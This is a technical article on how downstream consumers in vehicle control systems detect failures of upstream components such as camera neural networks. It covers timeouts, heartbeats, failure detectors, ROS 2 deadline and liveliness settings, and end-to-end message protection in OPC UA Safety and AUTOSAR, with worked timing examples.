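# Detecting failure of upstream AI components through downstream checks in control systems

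## Why must the consumer detect a failure that the producer does not report?

A control system measures its surroundings, decides what to do and moves a machine, many times a second. In a modern car, aircraft or robot, several programs share this work. One turns camera images into a list of objects, another estimates the vehicle's position, a third plans a path and a fourth computes steering and braking commands. A component that publishes messages for others to act on is a producer, and one that uses those messages to decide or to control is a consumer. Most components in the chain are both.

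When a producer fails, the consumer usually keeps running on either the last message it received or a new one that is wrong. Engineers therefore add downstream checks, which the consumer or a separate monitor applies to messages before they affect the brakes, the steering or a motor. Many systems rely on the failed component to report its own failure, which is simpler but does not work for some failures, including several of the dangerous ones.

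### The pipeline, and a car at 25 m/s

In a vehicle's control system, a sensor such as a camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) usually sends raw data to a learned model, which is a component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour its developers fitted to data. The model turns the raw data into a description of the road. The planner then picks a path and a speed, the controller computes the commands that keep the vehicle to them, and the actuators carry out the commands.

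Real systems branch more than this. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) traces the flow of data in Autoware, an open-source package for automated driving. One chain estimates the vehicle's position under a 20 ms deadline, while another detects and tracks objects on a 100 ms timer. Both feed the planner, and control runs on a 30 ms timer.

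These parts exchange data by publish-and-subscribe messaging. A producer publishes each message under a named topic, and the messaging software delivers a copy to every component subscribed to that topic. The producer doesn't need a list of its subscribers, so new ones are easy to add, but it also has no record of what any of them needs the data for.

A car is travelling on a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A neural network reads the forward camera and publishes the car's position in its lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead 20 times a second. A controller subscribes to both values and runs 100 times a second. A new message arrives every 50 ms, so the controller uses each one for five cycles, during which the car travels 1.25 m. Because the controller normally reuses old values, it has no way to distinguish a network that has failed from a healthy one in the first 50 ms after a message.

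The faster a vehicle moves, the farther it travels between sensor readings. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the safety software of a full-size driverless race car whose satellite receivers report 20 times a second. At 150 mph, the car travels over 10 feet (about 3 m) between readings.

### Faults, errors and the ways a producer fails

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) gives the definitions that most of this literature uses. A failure occurs when the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error.

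Suppose the training images for the camera network contained no low flatbed trailers. That gap is a fault, and it lies dormant until such a trailer appears ahead. The network then computes wrong internal values, which are the error, and publishes a distance of 60 m for a trailer 25 m away, which is the failure. For the controller, this failure is an external fault, which can cause an error and then a failure in the controller itself. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a guide to the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, likewise treats a component's failure as a fault of the larger system that contains it.

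Sensor faults can cause safety violations even when a driving system has other sensors that could compensate. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents a tool that injects camera and lidar faults into Apollo, an industrial driving system that combines several sensors, and searches for the fault settings that do harm. The tool found safety violations, and physical experiments supported the results. The evaluation counted violations without grading their severity.

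Producers can fail in several ways, and the motorway car shows how differently they look from downstream.

| Failure of the camera network | What reaches the controller |
|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing more; the last distance stays in memory |
| Omission | Most messages, with an occasional gap of 100 ms or more |
| Lateness | A well-formed message about the road as it was 200 ms, or 5 m, ago |
| Value failure | A punctual, well-formed message with 60 m in place of 25 m |
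| Erratic output | Messages at irregular times with meaningless content |
| Inconsistent output | 25 m, while the planner receives 60 m for the same moment |

Engineers often call the inconsistent case a Byzantine failure. It is hard to detect because each consumer may hold a value that is believable on its own. Late data are more common. Computing time in a driving system varies with the scene and the processor's other work, and Yano and Azumi conclude that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines on the road. They also point out that correct timing is a property of the whole chain from sensor to actuator. The vehicle can act on data that are too old even when every program delivers a correct result.

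If every producer were fail-silent, giving either correct output or none, a consumer could detect every failure with a timeout, the waiting time after which it treats a missing message as a failure. Fail-silence is a matter of degree, however, and Avižienis and colleagues define it with the qualification "to an acceptable extent". Designers can bring a computer closer to it by running two processors on the same input and cutting the output when they disagree. This protects against a broken processor but not against a network that is wrong because of its training, since two copies of the same network compute the same wrong distance, agree and pass it on.

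Value failures from learned models are therefore the hard case. Harder and colleagues distinguish code that does not run, sensors that give bad data or none, and algorithms that run normally but produce an unsafe output. They rate a missed obstacle as highly critical because the car might not try to avoid it. Yet their inventory of signals, which lists the safety component responsible for each one, lists "None" for the neural network's detections of opposing cars.

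### What a failed producer can report about itself

A crashed process can't send an error message. A hung process can be worse because it may keep reporting that it is healthy. Programs commonly run several tasks at once, so the task that sends the status flag may continue after the one that computes distances has locked up, and the flag then stays at "healthy" for as long as the power is on. Even a working status mechanism misses faults outside what it tests. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, for example, an air data unit sent false values marked as valid.

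A trained neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, defined for every array of pixels of the right size. Given a black image, an image taken through a muddy lens or a scene unlike anything in its training data, it still returns a lane position and a distance in the usual format. No operation fails, so the surrounding program has no exception to catch. A network that publishes a list of objects can also return an empty list, which is identical whether the camera is blinded or the road is clear.

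Operators of large cloud services have met the same problem in systems without learned models. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, drew on experience with production systems and attributed major breakdowns mostly to subtle underlying faults rather than clean stops. They found that a system's own failure detectors may miss problems that already affect the applications using it. AWS's *Gray failures* gives the example of a service whose detector triggers when the average response time exceeds 60 ms. Three applications measure response times of 50, 53 and 56 ms, which average 53 ms. If the third application's figure rose to 70 ms, and all three sent equal traffic, the average would reach only about 58 ms and the detector would not trigger. The same mechanism can occur in a car, where the detector measures a quantity that suits the producer and the damage appears in a different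 quantity at one consumer.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the general form of this reasoning. It considers a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return bad data, the software may make a mistake while copying between buffers, a processor or its memory may glitch, the network may drop or change packets, and either machine may crash halfway. Engineers could make each step more reliable, or the program could read the finished copy back from B's disk and compare its checksum (a short number computed from the contents) with that of the original. The program would need this comparison even if the network were perfect, because other steps could still fail. The paper argues that a function of this kind can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends.

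"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that verified a checksum on each hop from one gateway computer to the next. Application programmers took this to mean that transmission was reliable, but the checksums did not protect data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes in memory about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

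In a control system, the requirements also depend on the consumer. A 2 m error in distance does little harm at 80 m but may cause a crash at 8 m. A dashboard display can tolerate a value half a second old, but a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s moves 12.5 m in that time, so its controller would be using an outdated position. Only the people who design a particular consumer can specify what data it needs, how accurate the data must be and when it must arrive, and a producer with six subscribers has no single threshold that suits them all. Saltzer and colleagues make a related point about live telephone calls, where a slightly damaged packet is better than a perfect one that arrives late, and the same is mostly true of control.

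The consumer's check also has to run when no message arrives. In Autoware, some programs start on a timer and others only when a message arrives, and a check inside the second kind never runs if the producer has stopped. *Maxwait* (2026) gives an emergency-braking program its own timer, so that it detects missing inputs within a bounded time. This works even when the whole network is down, provided the receiving computer is still running.

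In file transfer, the sender holds the original, so a checksum can show whether the copy matches it. A camera network has only an estimate of the distance to the car ahead, and a checksum that it computes over a wrong estimate will still verify. To detect value failures, the consumer therefore needs another source of knowledge, such as physical limits, earlier values or a second sensor.

### The case for checking at the source

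There is a decent argument for detecting failures at the producer, which has access to information that the consumer never receives, such as dropped frames, an overexposed image or an overheating processor. Tesla's degradation detection, which looks for impaired camera visibility, is one such check. Checking at the producer can also stop a bad value before it spreads.

Saltzer and colleagues concede that repeating the same tests in every consumer takes computing time and engineering effort. They call their argument "not an absolute rule" and add that greater reliability in the lower layers can be well worth having for performance. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37% of the time and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time, so a program that checked only at the end would spend most of its time resending files.

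Separate checks can also lead to different reactions. If the controller rejects a distance and brakes while the planner accepts it and begins a lane change, the car does something no designer intended.

The usual reply is to use both, as the race car does. Its filter combines satellite, motion and wheel-speed data into a position estimate 100 times a second, together with a covariance, the filter's own measure of the estimate's uncertainty. When the covariance exceeds a threshold, a separate downstream program switches to the plain satellite position at 20 readings a second, and the car slows down to match. Only the filter can compute this covariance, and because one program chooses the position source for all consumers, the consumers don't react inconsistently. The check would still pass a wrong position that came with a small covariance.

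I find the definition of trust in Avižienis and colleagues useful here.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence. If a consumer has no means of tolerating certain failures of a producer, its designers have trusted the producer not to fail in those ways, perhaps without thinking about it.

### How long the consumer has

A check that detects a failure too late is useless, so every check needs a time limit. ISO 26262 calls this limit the fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, quote the definition: the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to the possible occurrence of a hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time.

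Suppose the motorway car is following another at a distance of 25 m, both at 25 m/s. The vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s², and at the same moment the camera network freezes, so the controller keeps reading 25 m and holds the car's speed. After *t* seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ × 6 × *t*², reaching zero at *t* = √(50/6), or about 2.9 s. If contact is the hazardous event, the fault-tolerant time interval is 2.9 s.

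But the car cannot wait that long to brake. If it also brakes at 6 m/s², it needs the same stopping distance as the vehicle ahead, plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. The 25 m gap allows exactly one second of delay. Detection, decision and the build-up of brake pressure must all fit into that second, which is 20 messages or 100 controller cycles. A shorter gap or harder braking by the vehicle ahead would leave less time.

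If the wheels are 0.85 m from the lane marking and a false lane position produces a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car crosses the line in about 0.75 s. To prevent this, counter-steering of equal strength has to begin within roughly half a second.

The hazardous event can be taken to begin at contact or at the last moment when braking still helps, and this choice changes the answer here from 2.9 s to 1 s. Jones and colleagues report that the onset is currently judged subjectively. They propose instead to compute a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as proximity, relative speed and visibility, with a set threshold for each situation. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) similarly criticizes the standard for requiring engineers to identify the interval and divide it up while offering very little guidance on how.

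Components between the producer and the consumer can hide a failure for part of the time available to respond. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car that approaches a stopped vehicle. A tracker stores earlier detections and drops the vehicle only after the detector has missed it 9 times in a row; 5 further misses lead to a crash. At 20 images a second, the tracker would hide the failure for 0.45 s, and a consumer that checked only the tracker's output would have 0.25 s left to respond.

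## How does a consumer know that its producer has stopped?

The motorway car's camera network normally sends a message every 50 ms. When the messages stop, the controller has to use its own clock to measure the time since the last one.

### Timeouts, heartbeats and watchdog timers

The consumer runs a timeout. It records the time whenever a message arrives, and in every control cycle it checks how much time has passed since the last one. If that exceeds a set limit, it treats the producer as failed. A consumer that starts timing only at the first message will never detect a producer that failed to start, so in a careful design the consumer treats the producer as failed until the first message arrives.

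The consumer can apply its timeout directly to the data when the producer sends at a fixed rate, as the camera network does. Other producers send only when they have something to report. A program that publishes a warning when a tyre loses pressure is normally silent, so the consumer can't tell from silence whether it has stopped. Such a producer also needs to send a heartbeat, a short periodic message that shows only that the sender is running, and the consumer applies its timeout to the heartbeat.

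A watchdog timer works on the producer's side. It is usually a hardware counter in or beside the processor that counts down from a set value. The producer's program must restart the count before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the count runs out and the circuit resets the processor or switches the processor's outputs to a safe state. Some watchdogs also treat restarting the count too early as a fault, which helps catch a program stuck in a short loop.

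A watchdog may get a hung producer running again, but it doesn't notify the consumer. The controller still needs its own timeout because it receives nothing while the camera computer restarts, which may take many seconds.

### How long the timeout may be

Suppose the controller uses a timeout of 150 ms, which is three message periods, and checks it in every 10 ms cycle. The next check comes at most 10 ms after the timeout expires, so the controller notices the silence at most 160 ms after the last message arrived. The car travels 4 m in 160 ms.

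Whether that is fast enough depends on what the car does in the meantime. Suppose the road enters a bend with a radius of 625 m just as the network stops. The old steering command keeps the car going straight, so it accelerates sideways relative to its lane at 25²/625 = 1 m/s².

If this acceleration is *a*, then after a time *t* the car has drifted by ½*at*² and is moving sideways at speed *at*. An equal correction takes another *t* to stop the drift, and the car moves a further ½*at*² in that time, for a total of *at*². If the wheels start 0.9 m from the lane marking, *t* can be at most √0.9, or about 0.95 s, and detection and reaction must both happen within that time.

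The table applies the same 160 ms to this case and to the two hazards worked out earlier for this car.

| Situation | Time for detection and reaction | Left for reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways error of 1 m/s², 0.9 m of margin | 0.95 s | 0.79 s |
| Sideways error of 3 m/s², 0.85 m of margin | 0.53 s | 0.37 s |
| Vehicle 25 m ahead brakes at 6 m/s² | 1.0 s | 0.84 s |

The data in the last message was also already old when it arrived. If the camera took the image 100 ms earlier, the car may already have been steering by an outdated position, and in the worst case that delay must also be subtracted from the time budget.

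The timeout has to be short because the car keeps moving while the consumer waits, but long enough to avoid false alarms. A 60 ms timeout would leave almost 0.1 s more for the reaction, but a single lost message would cause a false alarm.

### Why a dead producer looks like a slow one

In distributed computing, a failure detector is a program that reports which other programs seem to have crashed. These reports are called suspicions, and they may be wrong. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, describe detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every program that crashes. Accuracy limits false suspicions, and in its strongest form the detector never suspects a program before it crashes. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a detector can be complete by permanently suspecting every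 program, or accurate by never suspecting any.

When message delays have no upper bound, no detector can guarantee that it will catch every crash and never declare a false one. Suppose the camera network crashes at noon in one case, and in another it keeps running but its messages sit in a queue until one o'clock. Until one o'clock, the controller receives nothing in either case, so any rule it applies must give the same answer in both. A rule that declares a crash after ten minutes is wrong in the second case. Waiting longer doesn't help because the delay could be longer still, and a rule that never declares a crash misses the real one.

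A consumer can tell a failure from a late message if the delay has a known upper bound. If the producer sends every 50 ms and each message takes between 0 and 20 ms, two arrivals are never more than 70 ms apart, so a longer silence proves a failure. Computers that drive vehicles rarely guarantee such a bound, and Yano and Azumi concluded that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines on them.

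Chandra and Toueg outline a practical compromise. When a message arrives from a suspected program, the consumer withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that program. In many real systems the false suspicions then stop. A car can lengthen the timeout only until it reaches the time budget.

A controller often does not need to distinguish a stopped producer from a slow one. A lane position that arrives 2 s late is as useless for steering as one that never arrives, so the controller can react the same way at first. The difference matters later, when the system must decide whether to restart the producer or resume using its messages.

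False alarms can still do harm. Chandra and Toueg design their algorithms for getting several computers to agree on a value so that false suspicions can delay a decision but can't produce a contradictory one. The equivalent for a car would be a fallback that is safe even if the producer was healthy all along, which hard braking in dense traffic is not.

### Detection speed and false alarms

A guarantee that a detector will "eventually" suspect a crashed program is of little use in a car. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) replaces it with three measurable quantities. Detection time is the time from the crash until the detector begins to suspect the program permanently. Mistake recurrence time is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next, and mistake duration is how long a false suspicion lasts.

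A single accuracy percentage would hide differences that matter. One detector might give a 4-second false alarm every 16 seconds, and another a 1-second false alarm every 4 seconds. Both are right 75% of the time, but if each false alarm makes the car brake, the second detector makes it brake four times as often.

Chen and colleagues found two faults in the ordinary timeout, both caused by starting the timer when a message arrives. If one message arrives unusually early, the timer for the next also starts early, which makes a false alarm more likely. If the last message before a crash is delayed, the timer starts late, so the worst-case detection time is the timeout plus the longest possible message delay.

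Their own algorithm measures from the sending times instead. The producer sends numbered heartbeats at a fixed interval η. The consumer adds a fixed allowance δ to each heartbeat's sending time to get a freshness point, when it checks whether that heartbeat or a later one has arrived. If neither has, it suspects the producer until one does.

Detection takes longest when the producer crashes immediately after sending a heartbeat. The next heartbeat would have been due η later, and its freshness point comes δ after that, so detection takes at most δ + η, however long messages take to arrive. Chen and colleagues proved that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is more likely to be right at a random moment. This version needs synchronized clocks, which are easy to arrange when both programs run on one computer.

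One example requires detection within 30 s and at most one false alarm a month on average, with false alarms lasting no more than a minute on average. If 1% of messages are lost and the average delay is 20 ms, the procedure gives a heartbeat every 9.97 s and an allowance of 20.03 s. A false alarm then occurs only if three heartbeats in a row are lost or late.

The same formulas apply to the motorway car. We assume that the network loses 1% of messages independently and delivers the rest within 20 ms.

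| Allowance δ, with a message every 50 ms | Longest detection time | Messages lost in a row before a false alarm | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 150 ms | 2 | about 8 minutes |
| 120 ms | 170 ms | 3 | about 14 hours |

An extra 20 ms makes false alarms a hundred times rarer because it gives a third message time to arrive. After two losses, the third message is due just as the plain 150 ms timeout expires, so a slight delay sets off the alarm. A timeout of 170 ms would be better, and every case in the first table leaves enough time for it.

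The 14-hour figure depends heavily on losses being independent. Chen and colleagues point out that losses are independent only if heartbeats are far enough apart. At 50 ms, one burst of work on a shared processor can delay several messages in a row. Engineers should therefore record the gaps between arrivals on the actual vehicle, under load, before they choose the number.

### Suspicion on a sliding scale

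Consumers may need different timeouts for the same producer. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) therefore proposes a detector that outputs a level of suspicion, which rises as the silence continues. Each application sets its own thresholds for acting on that level. In the paper's example, a master computer distributes jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At a moderate level, it gives that worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level, it removes the worker from its list.

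The detector keeps a record of recent gaps between heartbeats and uses it to estimate how unusual the present silence is. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a toolkit for distributed programs, computes the level as

φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(*t*))

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of past gaps. F(*t*) is thus the estimated probability that a gap is no longer than *t*. A φ of 1 corresponds to a 10% chance that a healthy producer would stay silent this long, and a φ of 3 to a 0.1% chance.

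Suppose the gaps between messages on the motorway car average 50 ms with a standard deviation of 10 ms. After 80 ms of silence, three standard deviations above the mean, 1 − F is 0.00135 and φ is 2.87. After 100 ms, φ is about 6.5, which means the chance of a gap lasting longer than that is about one in 3.5 million.

If the network loses 1% of messages, about one gap in every hundred lasts 100 ms. Even with those gaps in the record, the estimated probability of such a gap is only about one in 200,000. The normal distribution suits small variations in timing but badly underestimates how often lost messages leave long gaps, so designers shouldn't read φ as a literal probability.

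Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector for a week on a link between Japan and Switzerland, with about ten heartbeats a second and nearly 6 million samples. It performed as well as earlier adaptive detectors, so its advantage was flexibility. In a 2013 Akka discussion, Assembla's *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, one developer argued for a simpler default because most users only adjusted the length of pause they would accept. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* still uses the formula and sends heartbeats once a second by default.

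Adaptation is also risky in control systems. When messages become irregular, φ rises more slowly and detection takes longer, but the car has no more time to respond. An accrual detector in a vehicle would also need a fixed maximum timeout.

### Heartbeats from a program that has stopped working

A producer can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing useful work. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes this problem in a software library for communicating with drones. The library itself sends heartbeats for as long as its main object exists, even if the application using it has hung. An autopilot set to take emergency action when it loses contact with its ground station would therefore not detect a loss.

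MAVSDK offers an optional watchdog to correct this. The application must feed the watchdog by regularly calling a function, and the library sends heartbeats only if the latest call was within a set timeout. Heartbeats don't begin until the first call, and then go out once a second. The timeout must be at least 2 s, because with a shorter one a single late call could suppress a heartbeat.

The call that feeds the watchdog should come at the end of the work that the consumer depends on. If a separate timer thread makes the call, the heartbeats will continue while the rest of the application is deadlocked, which is the fault the watchdog was meant to prevent. Even with the call in the right place, heartbeats can continue for almost 2 s after the application hangs, and the autopilot's own timeout starts only after they stop. This total delay may be acceptable for a lost ground station but is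 far too slow for steering a car.

Android Open Source Project's *Health monitoring* applies the same principle to programs on vehicle computers. The programs typically send each heartbeat directly after their main work. A monitor marks a program as unhealthy when the silence exceeds the heartbeat period times the permitted number of periods, plus the duration of the task. The example settings of 500 ms, two periods and 200 ms give a limit of 1.2 s, in which a car moving at 25 m/s travels 30 m. Such a monitor can determine when to restart a program, but the controller still needs its own, shorter timeout.

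### Heartbeats that wait unread

A consumer can also wrongly conclude that a healthy producer has stopped because the consumer's own computer is slow. The heartbeats have arrived but are still in a queue when the timeout expires. *Accurate Timeout Detection Despite Arbitrary Processing Delays* (Ma and Wang, 2018) measured such delays on ordinary servers. In a Java program with 32 GB of memory, pauses to reclaim unused memory lasted up to 26 s. A flood of abnormal network packets delayed heartbeats by more than 2 s.

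SafeTimer checks for heartbeats that have arrived but not yet been processed before it reports a failure. When the timeout expires, the receiver sends itself marker messages, called barriers, through its own network card. The card sorts incoming packets into several queues, so SafeTimer sends one barrier through each. It directs heartbeats and barriers into one first-in, first-out queue. Once all the barriers have come through, any heartbeat that reached the card before the deadline must also have come through, unless the computer dropped it. SafeTimer then reads the counts of dropped packets and reports a failure only if it finds neither a heartbeat nor a drop.

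SafeTimer has a matching rule for the sender. Each heartbeat sent on time extends the period in which the sender may transmit. If a heartbeat is late, the period runs out and SafeTimer discards every new packet from that sender. This stops a slow computer from sending messages after others have declared it dead and a backup has taken over. The rule requires only checking the clock before each packet leaves, whereas a command to kill the slow program could itself be delayed.

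Ma and Wang tested SafeTimer with a 1 s timeout and injected delays of 2 s. An ordinary timeout reported false failures wherever they delayed heartbeats on the receiving side, while SafeTimer reported none. SafeTimer also blocked the slow sender in every test. For small packets, it reduced throughput by 1.6% to 2.4% and lengthened the slowest 1% of response times by 0.7% to 2.7%. For packets of 4 KB or more, the overhead was below 1%. The method depends on assumptions about delays in the network itself.

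SafeTimer suits a data centre better than a moving car. If the controller's computer stalls for 2 s, the waiting heartbeats show that the camera network is healthy, but the car has still gone 50 m without new steering commands. SafeTimer is designed to avoid false alarms, so it also withholds its report when a barrier goes missing. In a car, a late alarm may do more harm than a false one. The controller should react to the missing data at once, and can then use a check like SafeTimer's to find out which computer to restart.

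The sender's rule is easier to apply elsewhere. It would help wherever a backup planner takes over from a slow one, because if both planners sent commands, they could steer the car in different directions.

### A live program with nothing useful to send

A program can also keep sending heartbeats after its useful output has stopped. For example, if the camera cable comes loose, the loop finds no new image, skips the network and still sends its heartbeat at the end.

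Android's health monitor covers part of this with a separate heartbeat, which the listener sends whenever it receives a message that matters to it. Each heartbeat carries the time when the producer created the data, so the monitor can detect messages that come too rarely or take too long to arrive. The documentation suggests a delay limit of 30 ms for messages within one virtual machine.

This arrangement tests the data the listener receives, rather than the producer's general health. If the producer sends at a fixed rate, a timeout on the data does the same with fewer parts. When the road is clear, it's better for the camera network to publish an empty object list 20 times a second than to stay silent, because then silence always means a fault.

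### Deadline, liveliness and lifespan in ROS 2

Developers don't have to write all of these timers themselves. ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robots, commonly sends its messages through software that follows the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard, which has built-in timing checks. Burek (2019) argued in *ROS QoS* that ROS 2 should offer three of these checks, called deadline, lifespan and liveliness. *Quality of service*, from micro-ROS, the version of ROS 2 for small processors, defines the deadline as the expected period between messages and the lifespan as the age at which a message expires. Liveliness requires a publisher to show that it is alive within a set time, called the lease duration.

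*Quality of Service (QoS)*, a set of notes on ROS 2, describes two ways for a publisher to show that it is still running. The system handles automatic liveliness whenever the program publishes any message, while manual liveliness requires the publisher itself to signal on each topic.

| Setting | What the middleware does | What it leaves undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Reports a gap longer than the agreed period | Punctual messages with old or wrong content |
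| Lifespan | Drops a message that has waited too long since publication | Old sensor data in a new message; an old value already in the controller's memory |
| Automatic liveliness | Reports a program that has gone silent altogether | One silent topic in a program that still publishes others |
| Manual liveliness | Reports a publisher that hasn't signalled within the lease | A hung task, if a separate timer thread sends the signal |

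On the motorway car, a 170 ms deadline on the lane position could replace the hand-written timeout. The controller's program must still run the function that handles the missed-deadline report, and if its only thread is busy, the report waits like any other message. Lifespan needs to be used with a deadline, because the controller receives nothing when a message is dropped, just as when a message never arrives.

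Developers also have to turn these checks on. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* lists deadline, lifespan and lease duration as "default" in the standard profile, and in *QoSProfile* a value of zero means no deadline and an unlimited lifespan. The settings at both ends must also be compatible. If the controller requests a 170 ms deadline and the camera program offers none, DDS does not connect them, and the controller receives no lane positions.

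A camera program that republishes its last result every 50 ms satisfies all four settings. To detect this, the controller needs each result to include the time the camera took the image.

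## How does a consumer know that a message is intact, current and from the right sender?

A timeout shows the controller that the camera network has stopped sending. While messages keep arriving, the controller has to check that each one is still what the camera program sent and is recent enough to steer by. The usual method is end-to-end protection, in which the sending program adds a sequence number, identifiers and a checksum to each message, and the receiving program checks them before using the content. Engineers then don't have to prove that every switch, cable and driver program in between works correctly.

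### The catalogue of communication faults

IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety messages on industrial networks, lists eight ways communication can go wrong. OPC Foundation's *5 General* matches each one to the measures that detect it. ISO 26262 lists the same eight for cars. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardizes vehicle software, repeats the ISO 26262 definitions in *Requirements on E2E* (2020).

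| Fault | What happens | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | The content changes on the way | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | The same message arrives more than once | Message number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | Messages arrive in the wrong order | Message number |
| Loss | A message never arrives | Message number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | A message arrives later than expected | Timeout |
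| Insertion | An extra message appears in the stream | Message number |
| Masquerade | The consumer accepts a false message as genuine | Message number, identifiers, checksum |
| Incorrect addressing | A message comes from the wrong sender or reaches the wrong receiver | Identifiers |

ISO 26262 adds three more faults. The first two are a blocked channel and a message that reaches only some of its receivers. A consumer that receives nothing can detect either with its timeout. The third is the inconsistent, or Byzantine, failure described earlier. A checksum detects it if the network altered one copy, but not if the sender produced two versions.

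Many corrupted messages never reach the consumer's checksum test and appear to the consumer only as gaps in the message sequence. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) points out that lower layers, such as Ethernet, have their own checksums and discard damaged messages.

### OPC UA Safety, step by step

OPC UA is a communication standard for industrial machines, and its extension OPC UA Safety lets safety devices exchange data over an ordinary network. The producer can't detect communication errors in this scheme, so the consumer does all the checking. The OPC Foundation's *7.2.2 Behaviour* defines the consumer as a set of states with exact rules for moving between them. A normal cycle runs as follows.

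1. The consumer restarts its timer, adds 1 to a 32-bit monitoring number and sends the new number to the producer in a request.
2. It waits for a response with a changed monitoring number. The producer copies the number from the request, so a response that still has the previous number is a repeat, and the consumer ignores it.
3. It computes the checksum of the response and compares it with the one that arrived.
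4. It compares the identifiers and the monitoring number with the values it expects. The number must now match the request exactly, so an old response from a faulty router fails here even though its number has "changed".
5. It passes the data to the control program.
6. It looks at the timer again, in case time ran out during the tests, and then returns to step 1.

The producer's identifier combines a largely random 128-bit value, a device number and a signature of the data's structure. Because of that signature, the test also fails if a software update has changed the message layout at only one end.

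If the timer runs out, the consumer stops delivering received data and instead delivers fail-safe substitute values, which are binary zeros, together with a flag. The control program has to read that flag because a zero can also look like a real reading. On the motorway car, a distance of zero would mean an imminent crash, while a lane position of zero could mean the car is centred. The specification allows the control program to choose other safe values when it sees the flag.

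When a checksum or identifier test fails, the consumer at first only discards the response and sends a new request, while the control program keeps the last good value. The consumer doesn't restart its main timer, so a good response must still arrive within the original time. It also starts a second timer, which measures the interval between errors. If another error occurs before a set interval has passed, the consumer switches to substitute values, and a person must acknowledge the fault before real data return. The second timer also starts when the connection starts, so a single error soon after start-up has the same effect.

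That rule suits a factory press, where an operator can look for obstacles and push a button, but a car on a motorway needs a fallback that works without an operator.

The producer must have built the response after the consumer's latest request, because the response contains that request's monitoring number. The consumer can therefore limit the message's age with its own timer, even if the two ends' clocks disagree. OPC Foundation's *9 System requirements (SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer)* requires the consumer, after a restart, to continue from a stored monitoring number, start from a random one or use an equivalent method. If it always started from the same number, an old response in a router's memory could match a new request.

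If a producer answers repeated requests with its current values, a brief stop signal can still fall between two responses and be missed. The producer must therefore hold the signal either until the monitoring number has changed twice or for twice the consumer's timeout, which is the longest that delivery can take.

### AUTOSAR's counter, data ID and status

The motorway car's camera network publishes without waiting for requests, and AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection supports this one-way pattern. The producer adds a counter that goes up by 1 with each message, a checksum, and a data ID unique to that kind of message. In some AUTOSAR profiles, which are fixed combinations of these measures, the producer doesn't send the data ID, but both ends include it in the checksum calculation, so a message of the wrong kind fails the checksum test.

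The receiver subtracts the last counter value from the new one. A difference of 1 means the next message has arrived, 0 means a repeat, and 2 or more means messages are missing. Small counters also need a timeout, because if a counter has only 16 values, the next value looks correct after 16 messages in a row are lost. At 20 messages a second, losing that many takes over 0.8 s, and the 170 ms timeout calculated earlier expires long before then.

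Each test gives a status, and a state machine can combine the results of several tests into an overall state, such as no data, initializing, valid or invalid. AUTOSAR's receiver passes the result to the application, which determines the response, while the OPC UA consumer itself replaces the data.

AUTOSAR also describes a way to limit the use of old messages. The receiver gives each valid message an age of 0 and adds 1 every time it checks for new data. If messages are sent every 20 ms and an error must be detected within 160 ms, the receiver may use a message while its age is below 160/20 = 8. Like a timeout, this check has to run on the receiver's own schedule.

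### What a 32-bit checksum proves

Both schemes use a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The producer treats the message as a binary number and divides it by a fixed 33-bit number, called the generator, using arithmetic without carries. It appends the 32-bit remainder, which makes the whole message divisible by the generator. The consumer divides the received message by the same generator and checks that the remainder is zero. Real protocols add small variations, such as a starting value.

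A corruption flips some of the bits. The altered message is still divisible only if the pattern of flipped bits is itself a multiple of the generator. Of all the patterns of a given length, one in 2³² is such a multiple, so the chance that a random corruption passes is

1/2³² = 1/4,294,967,296 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 2.3 in 10 billion.

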